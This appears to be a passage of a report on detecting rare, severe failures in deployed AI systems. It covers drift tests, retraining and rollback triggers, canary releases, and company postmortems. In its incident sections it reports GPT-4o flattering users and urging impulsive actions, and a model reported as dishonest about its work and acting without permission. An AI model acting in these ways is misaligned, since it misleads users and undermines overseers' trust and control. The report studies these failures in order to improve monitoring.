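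Images often come without useful attributes. *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) follows up the 2019 work with a method that doesn't need them. A general-purpose image model converts each image into a list of features, and software then groups images with similar features and similar predictions from the medical model. The method needs labels only to measure accuracy within each group.

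They added two artificial marks to chest X-rays and recorded only one of them. The new method found a large performance gap caused by the unrecorded mark, while a breakdown by the recorded mark showed only a much smaller gap. On unaltered chest X-rays, the method found groups with less than 60% accuracy, while most groups were at around 90%. Breakdowns by recorded attributes such as age and sex found no group with accuracy that low.

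Their most extreme result was a group of 738 images of skin lesions, about 1% of the test set, for which the model was right only 5% of the time. Of those lesions, 721 were benign, so at least 680 of the roughly 700 errors were false alarms rather than missed cancers. The method also groups images by the model's predictions, so it may just have collected lesions that the model called malignant, nearly all of which were benign. The method can find groups where errors are common, but a doctor still has to judge whether those errors are dangerous.

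A more basic weakness of clustering is that the network's features may not contain enough information to separate the images affected by a failure. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that developers train deep networks to disregard seemingly irrelevant variation between images, so the features may omit variation that can cause errors. The paper adds that detectors for unusual inputs find stark outliers but struggle with subtle differences in how an image was taken. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that methods for improving a model's performance on its worst group typically assume that developers already know the groups, but the records needed to define them may be incomplete or unavailable.

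Dolin and colleagues propose testing for a local change without naming any groups. An operator marks each prediction as correct or incorrect and compares the combined distribution of patient characteristics and correctness before and after deployment. Suppose a model gets worse for older patients but improves enough for younger ones to keep its average accuracy the same. The errors now fall on different people, and with enough data the test will detect this.

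The test assumes that cases within each period are independent, and it needs labels from both periods. The more characteristics an operator includes, the more cases the test needs to detect a change. The test can also raise an alarm when the mix of patients has changed but the model's accuracy for each kind of patient has not. An alarm does not identify the affected group. Dolin and colleagues list identifying that group and detecting gradual decline in particular groups as open problems.

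Few medical AI products seem close to this standard. Dolin and colleagues cite a review which found that only 9% of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after deployment.

### Failures that leave the gap unchanged

Even with perfect data on every group, a disparity metric cannot detect a failure that is equally common in all of them, because it measures only differences between groups. If the assistant recommends a fatal dose in response to one in 100,000 requests in every language, each language's error rate rises by 0.001 percentage points. The difference between languages would stay at zero even if the failure were a thousand times as common.

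A gap can also close because everyone does worse. Suppose the assistant's error rate is 4% for the language group and 2% for everyone else, and an update raises both to 5%. The gap falls from 2 percentage points to zero, so an alert on it would clear while the assistant made about 30,000 more errors a day. If an update instead cut everyone else's error rate to 0.5% and left the group's at 4%, the gap would widen and the alert would keep firing, although nobody was worse off.

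An operator can avoid the first of these mistakes by keeping the 2.5% alert on the average alongside the disparity alert, since a rise to 5% would trigger the average alert within the hour. Neither alert would detect fatal advice that occurs equally often in every language.

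## Do retraining and rollback triggers respond to rare severe failures?

Retraining and rollback triggers usually watch the same averages as alerts, so a rare severe failure seldom sets them off. Even when a trigger fires, retraining or rolling back may not remove the failure. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) describes and tests a complete system of such triggers for models that classify a stream of cases, such as flights or sensor readings. An operator could apply the same rules to the assistant.

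### A system with three responses

The system retrains a model only if three conditions hold. A drift detector must report a change in the error rate. Labels, which arrive 800 cases late, must be available for 70% of a training window of 2,700 cases. Accuracy over the latest 500 labelled cases must also be at least 5 percentage points lower than before the estimated start of the drift. If the detector reports a change but either other condition fails, the system alerts a person and keeps the current model. It also sends an alert if accuracy drops by less or the inputs look slightly abnormal.

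The fault behind the assistant's ten fatal dose recommendations a day lowers its accuracy by 0.001 percentage points. The fault would have to become 5,000 times as common to cause a 5-point drop by itself. At its actual rate, a random sample of 500 labelled cases has only a 0.5% chance of including a fatal answer. Even if the assistant got every request wrong from a group that makes up 1% of its traffic, those errors alone would not cause a 5-point drop.

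A retrained model has to pass a two-stage canary test before it replaces the old one. In the first stage, it handles 20% of cases until 300 of them have labels. In the second, it handles all cases until 600 have labels, while the old model makes predictions in the background for comparison. The system then discards the new model unless it has done better than the old one by a modest statistical standard.

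During the canary, the system rolls back for any of three main reasons:

- The new model's accuracy is more than 3 points below the old model's.
- The input data look corrupted, for example because a value has frozen or its average has moved far from normal.
- The new model does worse than always guessing the most common answer.

The check for corrupted inputs is the most promising of these for severe failures, because it needs no labels. Suppose a program that calculates drug doses starts reading patients' weights in pounds as kilograms. The doses would more than double, and a check on the inputs might reveal this before anyone was harmed. When Sadeghian and colleagues scrambled a stream's inputs, the check flagged 99.9% of the affected cases. They then changed the units in some of the data and removed a few values, a subtler corruption designed to evade the check, and it flagged only 0.5%.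 Flagging also does little for the people affected, because it keeps the corrupted cases out of the drift detector's data but doesn't stop the model from answering them.

After a rollback, the system enters a hold during which it normally cannot retrain. If the rollback was for poor accuracy, the hold lasts 1,500 cases, though the system can end it early if accuracy falls by about 15 points. If the rollback was for corrupted data, the hold lasts up to 5,000 cases and ends early once 200 cases in a row look clean. These holds sensibly prevent repeated retraining and rollback, but neither has an exception for a single severe failure.

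### Results on 13 data streams

Sadeghian and colleagues tested the system on eight public data streams, on subjects such as electricity, weather and forest cover, and on five more that they made by adding drift or corruption to these. They compared it with six simpler policies. One never responded, one only sent alerts, and one retrained on a schedule. Another retrained whenever the detector fired and deployed the new model immediately. The last two were variants of this policy, one that added a canary and one that retrained only when the expected benefit exceeded the cost.

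Each policy's score was the number of correct predictions minus the cost of its actions:

score = correct predictions − (retrains × *r*) − (alerts × 0.05*r*) − (rollbacks × 0.2*r*)

Here *r* is the number of prediction errors considered as bad as one retrain. If *r* is 100, a retrain has to prevent more than 100 errors to be worthwhile.

The researchers predicted that the full system would never do meaningfully worse than the simpler policies, and would do much better when labels were scarce, retraining was heavily penalized or inputs were corrupted. The results did not support this. When a retrain was penalized as much as one error, either scheduled retraining or immediate retraining after a detection had the highest average score on every stream. The full system's average rank was 3.65 among six policies, excluding the cost-aware policy, but no other policy's rank differed significantly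 from the full system's.

The full system did better when each retrain carried a larger penalty, measured in errors. On four streams it beat scheduled retraining, detector-triggered retraining and doing nothing, but only within a limited range of penalties. On the forest-cover stream, that range was about 146 to 1,706 errors per retrain. Below it, retraining more often was better, and above it, doing nothing was better. The other three of these streams all contained artificial changes. Four further streams had no such range, and on the remaining five the result depended on which cases the canary happened to receive.

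The results against the cost-aware policy were also mixed. That policy beat the full system on 10 of the 13 streams when a retrain counted as one or ten errors. When a retrain counted as 100 errors, the full system was ahead on five.

When the score penalized a retrain as much as one error, removing the canary from the full system raised the score on 11 of the 13 streams, lowered it on one and made no difference on the other. Removing the canary also removed rollback, because the system can only roll back during a canary. The canary seems to have rejected many models that would have been improvements. On the forest-cover stream, the system retrained about 60 times with a canary and 99 times without one, and the extra retrains improved the score despite the penalty.

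Rollback also did poorly on the subtle corruption it was meant to handle. In 22 of 30 runs, the system rolled back for poor performance after the corruption began, but it scored about 25,800 points lower than detector-triggered retraining on a stream of roughly 539,000 cases. One reason was that it waited for only 70% of the labels, so its new models had less training data.

The system avoided unnecessary retraining. On the streams with artificial changes, it retrained before the first change only an eighth to a third as often as the detector-triggered policy. On a stream of poker hands with almost no drift, it never retrained, while the scheduled policy retrained 379 times with no gain in accuracy. This is useful to an operator with an expensive model, but it is little evidence that the system prevents severe failures.

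### When every error has the same cost

The experiments gave every wrong prediction a penalty of one point, so they cannot show how well any of these policies handles severe failures. For example, removing the canary helped on 11 streams, by 167 to 18,621 points per run. Keeping it would have been better on all 11 if it had prevented one failure per run as harmful as 20,000 ordinary errors. The streams had no such failures, so this remains untested.

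Sadeghian and colleagues acknowledge that unequal costs could change the rankings. Their software allows different costs for false positives and false negatives, which matters in areas such as fraud detection. But the full system's triggers respond to accuracy, not to costs. Giving a fatal answer a cost of one million would change the score calculated afterward, but the system would still retrain and roll back at the same times.

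An operator could instead weight errors by severity in the trigger. If each fatal answer counted as 1,000 errors, one such answer among 500 labelled cases would add two errors per case to the average, far more than any sensible threshold. The trigger would then fire on a single confirmed case, but someone would still have to find that case first.

Sadeghian and colleagues also warn that responding to aggregate metrics alone could entrench unequal effects on different groups. They leave conditions for individual groups to future work.

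### A controller with a certified bound

*Drift-to-Action Controllers* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2026) describes a more cautious system, Drift2Act, which labels a random sample of the latest 1,024 cases and calculates an upper bound on the average error rate in that window. The bound is anytime-valid, meaning there is at most a 5% chance that the true rate ever exceeds it.

If the bound is at or below 20%, the model keeps running normally, perhaps with small adjustments. If the bound is higher, the system stops answering selected cases and passes them to a fallback, such as a human reviewer. It also schedules a rollback, or a retrain if it has rolled back too recently.

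Drift2Act restricts the model unless there is strong evidence that its error rate is acceptable, whereas the test by Podkopaev and Ramdas raises an alarm only when there is strong evidence that a model has got worse. With fewer labels, Drift2Act's bound on the error rate rises, so it restricts the model more readily. Restricting by default is sensible for a system that can do serious harm, provided the fallback is safe and has enough capacity.

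The method worked well for broad decline. On a stream of tissue images from several hospitals, the error rate exceeded the limit on 46 time steps when the system only raised alarms, on seven when it could also act, and on none when it also used the certified bound. The full controller detected drift only slightly sooner than the alarm-only system, after 20 steps instead of 22, but the error rate returned to an acceptable level after 62 steps instead of 210, so most of the benefit came from the response. The cost of its actions was 24.6 units, compared with 3.2 for alarms alone and 58 for a system that adapted the model continuously.

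But the bound applies to the average, and a limit of 20% allows 204 errors in a window of 1,024 cases, even if all of them are fatal. A stricter limit would help with ordinary errors but require more labels. The paper's basic formula requires at least 170 labels for the bound to fall below 20%, even when the sample contains no errors. And if the operator labelled all 1,024 cases, they would include one of the assistant's fatal answers only about 1% of the time.

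Lamaakal and colleagues include a monitor for drift in particular groups and suggest separate guarantees for them as future work.

### What a canary is likely to see

Canary releases are good at catching common defects. Waze estimates that they can prevent a quarter of all incidents on its services, including most of those that affect users, according to *Canary analysis*, a post by engineers at Waze and Google Cloud. A canary is much less likely to catch a severe failure that affects 1 in 100,000 requests, because the failure may not occur while the canary is running.

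Suppose an operator sends 5,000 requests to a new version of the assistant. The probability that at least one produces the fatal advice is:

1 − (1 − 0.00001)⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 4.9%

So about 95 times out of 100, the canary would contain no severe failures, and even a perfect reviewer who read every answer would find none. The table shows how this probability changes with the canary's length, if the canary receives 5% of the assistant's million daily requests.

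| Canary requests | Time | Chance of at least one severe failure | Average number of severe failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 2.4 hours | 4.9% | 0.05 |
| 50,000 | 1 day | 39% | 0.5 |
| 100,000 | 2 days | 63% | 1 |
| 300,000 | 6 days | 95% | 3 |

A company that updates its model once a month can run a six-day canary, but this is impractical for one that releases a new version every day, because Google strongly advises running only one canary at a time. Google also notes that a canary needs representative traffic, and that services with varied requests need more traffic. A chatbot is an extreme case, since a few hours of traffic may include hardly any questions about a particular drug.

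These figures give the chance that the failure occurs, which is higher than the chance that anyone notices it. If reviewers read one answer in ten, the 5,000-request canary has a 0.5% chance of revealing the fault. If the operator compares only error rates, a canary that includes a fatal answer will probably still pass, because 5,000 requests normally produce about 100 errors.

The canary in the retraining study is smaller still, with 900 labelled cases across its two stages. It would have a 0.9% chance of including one of the fatal answers. Sadeghian and colleagues calculate that the smallest accuracy difference the canary can reliably detect is roughly 2.4 to 4.7 points in the first stage and 1.7 to 3.4 points in the second, depending on how often the two models disagree. By the same formula, if exactly one of the two models is right in 5% of cases, detecting a difference of 0.001 points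 takes about 1.7 billion labelled cases.

Some canary tests measure more than the average. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (2022) describes engineers who treat long delays before playback as a severe problem even if they are infrequent. This approach suits rare failures better, but software can't measure whether medical advice is dangerous as reliably as it can time every playback.

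Another option is to count particular events in each version. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) presents a method that randomly assigns users to the old or new version, counts events such as errors, and can stop the canary as soon as the new version looks worse. An operator who counted severe failures separately would need very few of them to detect a more dangerous update. Suppose the canary gets 5% of traffic and reviewers find every severe failure in both versions. If both versions were equally dangerous, any given failure would have a 5% chance of coming from the canary, so a single failure there, with none in the old version, would already be evidence against the update. Under the same assumption, the chance that the first two failures both came from the canary would be 1 in 400.

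A long canary also limits harm while it runs. Over six days, the new version would give fatal advice to about three people, compared with about 60 if the operator had released it to everyone. This benefit ends when the canary passes and the operator releases the version in full.

### Why retraining seldom repairs a rare failure

Retraining on recent data works when the data contain enough examples of what the model gets wrong. A grocery forecast can recover from a change in shopping habits because thousands of recent purchases reflect the new habits. The assistant's fault affects 1 request in 100,000, so a training window of 2,700 cases would have only a 2.7% chance of including an example of it.

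More data helps only slowly. A common rule of thumb for regression models is to have about ten cases of an event for each factor used to predict it. At this failure rate, it takes a million requests on average to get ten cases. Each case also needs a correct label. If the user thanked the assistant for the fatal advice and nobody checked it, the conversation might enter the training data as an example of a good answer.

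Widening the window can also make the model worse. When Sadeghian and colleagues widened it from 2,700 to 4,000 cases, the average score rose by about 3,100 points on one set of streams but fell by about 43,500 points on two streams of insect-sensor data, where the longer window included more changes in the data.

Even when the training data include a rare failure, ordinary training gives it little weight, because training usually reduces the average error over all examples. The same averaging hides the failure in the metric. If all errors counted equally, a change that corrected one fatal answer but introduced two spelling mistakes would appear to make the model worse.

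Retraining could introduce a severe failure. This system trains the new model only on the recent window. If the old model learned to handle a rare case from earlier data, and the window doesn't include that case, the new model may get it wrong. The canary would probably miss the error because the case is also rare in live traffic.

An automatic retrain on recent data doesn't require anyone to know about the failure, but engineers can do much better once someone has found and understood it. They can collect or write many examples of the dangerous question, give them extra weight in training, and test the new model on other examples they held out.

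### When rollback helps

If a severe failure arrived with the latest version, rollback can remove it completely and much faster than retraining. Engineers do not need to understand the cause or collect examples. If an update made an assistant recommend fatal doses, restoring the previous version would stop it within minutes. Most incidents at Google follow a release, which is a strong reason to keep old versions ready to use.

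However, that experience comes from incidents that engineers noticed, and rare failures can go unnoticed for a long time. In the earlier example of a cumulative-sum chart with one false alarm a year, detection took about 173 days. With weekly releases, the assistant would have gone through about 25 more versions by then. Restoring last week's version would not remove the fault, and going back 25 versions would also undo about six months of repairs.

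Rollback doesn't help if the old version has the same fault. The assistant might have given the fatal advice since its first release, but to so few people that nobody connected the cases. A canary that compares the new version with the old one would also show no difference. In the retraining study, the only absolute test is whether the new model is more accurate than always guessing the most common answer. A model could pass that test and still be dangerous in rare cases.

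The cause may also lie outside the model. If a manufacturer doubles the strength of a medicine, advice that used to be safe can become dangerous, and every earlier version of the assistant would give the same outdated advice. If the assistant looks up doses in a database and someone enters a wrong value, restoring an old model would not fix the error. The operator would have to correct the entry or block those answers.

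An automatic rollback can also restore a dangerous defect that retraining had fixed. If engineers retrain the assistant because it sometimes recommends fatal doses, and the new version fixes this but makes more mild errors, a canary that compares average accuracy could reject the safer version. Sadeghian and colleagues warn that in fields such as healthcare and credit, rollback can silently restore a model whose known defects were the reason for retraining. They recommend keeping a person involved in these decisions.

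## How were failures detected in practice at AI companies?

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI had tested the update before release, and most of the quantitative results were good.

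### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

The tests included offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of questions on subjects such as maths, coding and personality. They also included an A/B test, in which a small group of users tries the new version while others keep the old one. OpenAI judged the A/B test by aggregate metrics: thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and usage patterns. Users who tried the update seemed to like it. They were also more likely to come back every day, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

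Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, and the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone opened a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. But OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022. OpenAI released the model because its metrics were good, despite the unease of a few people.

One of those metrics was poorly suited to detecting this fault. The update had added users' thumbs ratings to the rewards used to train the model, and OpenAI notes that such ratings can favour agreeable answers. The same preference that made the model more flattering would therefore also have improved its ratings in the A/B test. A larger test would have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion, and an alert on the share of thumbs-down ratings would probably not have been triggered.

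OpenAI finished the release on Friday 25 April, and users complained publicly right away. Late on Sunday night, the company changed the model's standing instructions. It began the rollback on Monday 28 April, which took about 24 hours. The response was quick, but the fault was unusually easy to see because it affected the default model and people could recognise it from a few messages.

The rollback did not remove the problem entirely. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had described "the last couple of" updates as too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that these included the late March version that OpenAI restored. OpenAI kept that version because going back further would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding.

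OpenAI afterwards promised to block releases over behavioural problems even when the A/B tests looked good. In September 2026 it held back a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model was not always honest about what it had done and sometimes pushed ahead with a task without asking permission. OpenAI stopped a serious fault before it reached the public, but the fault was probably not rare, since pre-release tests seldom reveal rare ones.

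### Three bugs in Claude

Anthropic's 2025 postmortem describes faults that were harder to see. On 5 August, a routing error began sending about 0.8% of requests to its Claude Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer conversations, which made the answers worse. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic between servers made the error far more common. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

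The dilution formula helps explain why the first three weeks were so quiet. Suppose Anthropic had used the imaginary assistant's alert, which fires when the overall error rate rises by 0.5 percentage points. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, the error rate among those requests would have had to rise by more than 62 percentage points to trigger it. With 16% misrouted, a rise of just over 3 points would have been enough.

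The rate per request was also a poor measure of how many people the bug affected. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Some were affected much more than others, because follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server.

Two more bugs followed in late August. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, or obvious errors into code. Anthropic rolled it back on 2 September, after eight days. The other sometimes made the software discard the most probable next word. Anthropic rolled it back for Haiku 3.5 on 4 September. It did the same for Opus 3 on 12 September, after noticing that users' complaints were consistent with the same bug.

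Users started complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not at first tell these reports from normal variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August, when the complaints had become more frequent and persistent. Engineers did not immediately connect a spike in complaints on 29 August with that day's traffic change. They deployed a fix for the routing error on 4 September, 30 days after the error began.

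Anthropic's benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks and canary releases did not reveal the decline that users were describing. The company says this was partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes, so a test that scores the final result can miss them. It also says it relied too much on noisy evaluations. Its privacy rules further slowed the investigation by limiting engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported.

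One of the fixes was a test for unexpected characters in the output. This test is much better suited to catching the Thai and Chinese characters than an average metric is, because even one in an English answer is suspicious.

### Complaints about coding tools

Anthropic had similar trouble the following spring. Its *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a month of complaints to three changes, and metrics played a different role in each.

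On 4 March 2026 Anthropic reduced the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code because long pauses had made the program look frozen. Its evaluations had shown slightly lower intelligence and much faster answers, and it considered the trade worthwhile. Users disagreed, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April. The evaluations had detected the drop in intelligence, but Anthropic had underestimated how much users would mind it.

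A bug released on 26 March was closer to a true detection failure. Anthropic intended to delete Claude's old reasoning only once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Instead, the software deleted it at every later turn, so Claude lost the reasons for its earlier actions and repeated itself. The change had passed human and automated reviews, several kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated experiments made the bug hard to reproduce, and engineers took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. They fixed the bug on 10 April.

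One metric might have caught this bug. Anthropic's *Lessons from building Claude Code* (2026) describes alerts on the cache hit rate, which measures how often the service can reuse earlier computation. The policy predates the bug, since Willison (2026) quoted it on 20 February. The bug lowered cache use, and Anthropic believes this is why some customers reached their usage limits unusually fast. Yet in its postmortem, Anthropic credits users with the discovery and does not mention a cache alert. The bug may have affected too few sessions to move the overall rate past the threshold, but this is a guess.

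The third change, on 16 April, was an instruction to keep answers short. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no decline. Anthropic later ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop, and removed the instruction on 20 April. An aggregate metric did show this fault, but only after complaints had prompted engineers to investigate.

A user also measured the wider decline from outside the company. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes Stella Laurenzo's audit of 6,852 Claude Code session files, which found that Claude had become quicker to edit code and less likely to study it first. Anthropic has not confirmed every claim in the audit, but the symptoms fit the three causes. If the audit is right, an average over many sessions could have shown the problem, had someone computed it.

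OpenAI had a similar experience with its programming tool, Codex, in autumn 2025. Tibo (2025) explains in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* that the team began investigating because of public complaints, although neither its own use of the tool nor its main product metrics showed a problem. The team found no single large fault, but it did find a bug that made the model switch languages mid-answer in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Metrics became more useful once the team broke them down. It ran evaluations on each type of hardware and analysed which conditions were associated with lower user retention. Both pointed to slightly worse performance on some older machines, which the team then removed.

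OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a similar case, in which the habit was harmless. After users complained that GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar, a safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins in its answers asked colleagues to count how often the word appeared. Its use had risen by 175%. A later breakdown showed that a "Nerdy" personality setting produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but two thirds of the mentions of goblins. By those figures, mentions were about 78 times as common in Nerdy responses as in the rest. No evaluation had flagged the habit, and the breakdown became possible only when someone knew which word to count.

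| Failure | Share of use | What first revealed it | Time until a fix or rollback began |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o sycophancy, April 2025 | Default model | Some testers before release, then users | 3 days after full release |
| Claude routing error, August 2025 | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, later up to 16% | Users | 30 days |
| Claude stray characters, August 2025 | Not published | Users | 8 days |
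| Claude Code reasoning default, March 2026 | Everyone who kept the default | Users | 34 days |
| Claude Code lost reasoning, March 2026 | Sessions resumed after an hour idle | Users | 15 days |
| Claude Code short answers, April 2026 | Not published | A broader evaluation, after complaints | 4 days |

These cases make metrics look worse than they probably are. The companies wrote most of these accounts because customers were complaining in public. A company has little reason to write publicly about a failure that an alert caught within five minutes and a rollback fixed, so internal records give a fairer picture.

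### Microsoft's incident records

*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) draws on incident records at Microsoft, which hosts OpenAI's models for business customers. The researchers compared hundreds of thousands of generative AI incidents from between June 2020 and February 2024 with an equal number from other cloud services. They also read a smaller set of high-severity incidents closely to classify symptoms, causes and repairs. Microsoft's policy prevented them from publishing exact counts.

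| | Generative AI | Other services |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents that people reported | 38.3% | 13.7% |
| Incidents that monitors detected | 61.7% | 86.3% |
| False alarms among monitors' reports | 11.0% | 3.8% |

Monitors still found most of the incidents, and about nine in ten of their reports were genuine. People also raised false alarms, in 6.6% of their reports on generative AI. But monitors found a considerably smaller share of incidents in AI services than in other services, and a considerably larger share of their alarms were false.

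The gap may exist largely because the AI services and their monitors were immature. Of the AI services, 45.9% were in development or preview, and engineers had adapted many of the monitors from tools for other kinds of cloud service. For every 100 incidents that monitors reported, there were about 26 different monitors for AI services and 74 for other services. The data end in early 2024, so monitoring at Microsoft may have improved since.

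Aggregate alerts can work well when a fault makes many calls fail. In one example from the study, a monitor raised a high-severity incident whenever more than 4% of a service's calls failed over 60 minutes. When it fired, the diagnostic details attached to the alert immediately showed engineers the cause, an application's expired secret keys. Chen and colleagues also find that engineers resolved incidents faster when a monitor had reported them, partly because the alerts often linked to instructions.

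Unlike an expired key, a bad answer often produces no error that software can count. In 14.5% of the high-severity incidents, the service ran normally but the output was invalid, because the answers were poor or a content filter had malfunctioned. Users often had to report these incidents. The researchers consider current methods for automatically detecting such answers neither cheap nor fully effective.

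In a newer Microsoft study, monitors performed better, but the failures were easier to detect. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) examined all 156 high-severity incidents on one AI platform from April to June 2025. Automated alerts detected 115 of them (74%) before customers reported anything. Every incident came with an HTTP error code, the number a server returns when it cannot complete a request normally. Timeouts and exhausted resources were the most common causes, and only about five incidents involved invalid output.

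Alerts still missed a quarter of these relatively conspicuous failures. Ranganathan and colleagues blame part of the detection delay on permissive thresholds and services with little traffic, and recommend thresholds that adjust to conditions.

Neither study provides much evidence about rare severe failures. Chen and colleagues describe high-severity incidents as typically disrupting service for many customers, so a fatal answer given to one person might not qualify. Incident records also include only failures that a person or monitor noticed, so a fatal answer that nobody reports cannot lower the monitors' score.

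### ChatGPT users in distress

The documented case closest to a rare severe failure began before the sycophantic update. In March 2025, Altman and other OpenAI leaders received a wave of strange emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as nobody else had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. One executive told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that this was how the company learned of the new behaviour.

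At the time, OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child abuse material, but were not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. Hill and Valentino-DeVries eventually found nearly 50 people who had gone through mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. These cases are far more serious than lost reasoning or stray characters, but they do not show how often the chatbot caused a crisis or made one worse.

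After releasing GPT-5 in August, OpenAI analysed a sample of conversations. It published its estimates in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), seven months after the emails. In a given week, about 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Hill and Valentino-DeVries put the number of weekly users at 800 million, so these percentages represent about 560,000 and 1.2 million people, though some may belong to both groups.

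These figures count people who may be in distress, and ChatGPT may have answered most of them well. But the figures do limit how much dangerous answers to these people could raise an average error rate. Possible signs of psychosis or mania appeared in 0.01% of messages. If ChatGPT had gone from answering all of those safely to answering all of them dangerously, its overall error rate would have risen by 0.01 percentage points, one fiftieth of the rise needed to trigger the imaginary assistant's alert. Signs of suicidal thoughts appeared in 0.05% of messages, so the same change there would have caused one tenth of the rise needed.

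Counting such messages separately is also difficult. Suppose a classifier recognises 99% of the messages with signs of psychosis or mania and wrongly flags 1% of the others. If one in 10,000 messages has these signs, the classifier would produce about 100 false flags for every correct one. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for rare diseases, and warns that small differences in method can change its estimates significantly. The clinicians it asked to judge ChatGPT's responses agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

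OpenAI therefore also used test conversations chosen because they were likely to produce bad answers. On more than 1,000 of them about mental health, the August version of GPT-5 gave acceptable answers 27% of the time, compared with 92% for an update in October. These percentages are a poor guide to failure rates in ordinary traffic, but the difference between them is far easier to measure than a change of 0.01 points. In real conversations about mental health, OpenAI estimates that the update reduced unsatisfactory responses by 65%. OpenAI has since added mental health emergencies and emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new models.

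By April 2025, the rate at which people returned to ChatGPT each day or week had become an important measure of success for OpenAI. This measure may have been misleading, because some of the users who came to harm were returning daily for many hours and would have counted as satisfied customers. Earlier research by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, including a month-long study of 981 people, had found that the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. That does not prove that heavy use caused those outcomes, since lonely or troubled people may use chatbots more. OpenAI now searches for conversations about suicide and self-harm, and can alert parents when a child indicates a plan to hurt themselves.

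## Can the rate of a rare failure be forecast before it is seen?

Anthropic and OpenAI learned of most of these failures only after they had reached users. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict failures that had not yet occurred even in testing. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so a question that gets a safe answer once may get a dangerous one if it is asked a thousand times. Two questions can both get safe answers in a test even though one is much more likely to get a dangerous one later. The method estimates this likelihood for each question, then extrapolates from the riskiest ones to the far larger number of questions that users will ask.

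### Elicitation probabilities

The elicitation probability of a query is the probability that a single answer to it shows a given behaviour. An operator can estimate it by sampling many answers to the same query and calculating the share that show the behaviour.

Testing only one answer per query can miss most of this risk. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal et al., 2026) tested several small open models on 313 harmful requests. When Llama 3.1 8B always chose the most probable next word, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

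### A worked example

Suppose the assistant's operator draws 999 questions about medicine doses at random from past traffic and samples 10,000 answers to each. The riskiest question gets a fatal recommendation in 100 of its answers, so its elicitation probability is 1%. The tenth riskiest gets a fatal recommendation in 10 answers, so its probability is 0.1%. If the operator had asked each question only once, the test would probably have found no fatal recommendations. By the rule of three, that result would have shown only that the rate was below about 0.3%.

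The next step converts each elicitation probability *p* into a score, using natural logarithms:

score = −log(−log *p*)

The score rises with *p* and spreads out probabilities that are close together near zero. The operator then uses each score's rank to estimate how rare it is. With 999 scores, an estimated 1 question in 1,000 would score at least as high as the highest, 2 in 1,000 at least as high as the second highest, and so on.

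| Rank | Share of questions at least this risky | Elicitation probability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1% | −1.53 |
| 2 | 1 in 500 | 0.55% | −1.65 |
| 5 | 1 in 200 | 0.22% | −1.81 |
| 10 | 1 in 100 | 0.1% | −1.93 |

Jones and colleagues take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating the logarithm of the share to the score. They justify the line with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. For many distributions, the highest values in a large sample approximately follow the Gumbel distribution, and in its upper tail the relationship between the logarithm of the share and the score is nearly straight.

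If *Q* is the score that one question in *n* reaches, the line gives:

log(1/*n*) = *aQ* + *b*

Since log(1/*n*) equals −log *n*, this rearranges to:

*Q* = −(log *n* + *b*) ÷ *a*

The invented scores lie exactly on a line with *a* = −5.68 and *b* = −15.58. For 100,000 questions, log *n* is 11.51 and *Q* is about −0.72, which corresponds to an elicitation probability of 13%. The assistant receives 1,000 dose questions a day, so it reaches 100,000 in 100 days. The operator should expect at least one of those questions to have about a one-in-eight chance of getting a fatal answer.

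That 13% is a forecast of the worst-query risk, the highest elicitation probability among *n* queries. The method also forecasts two other quantities.

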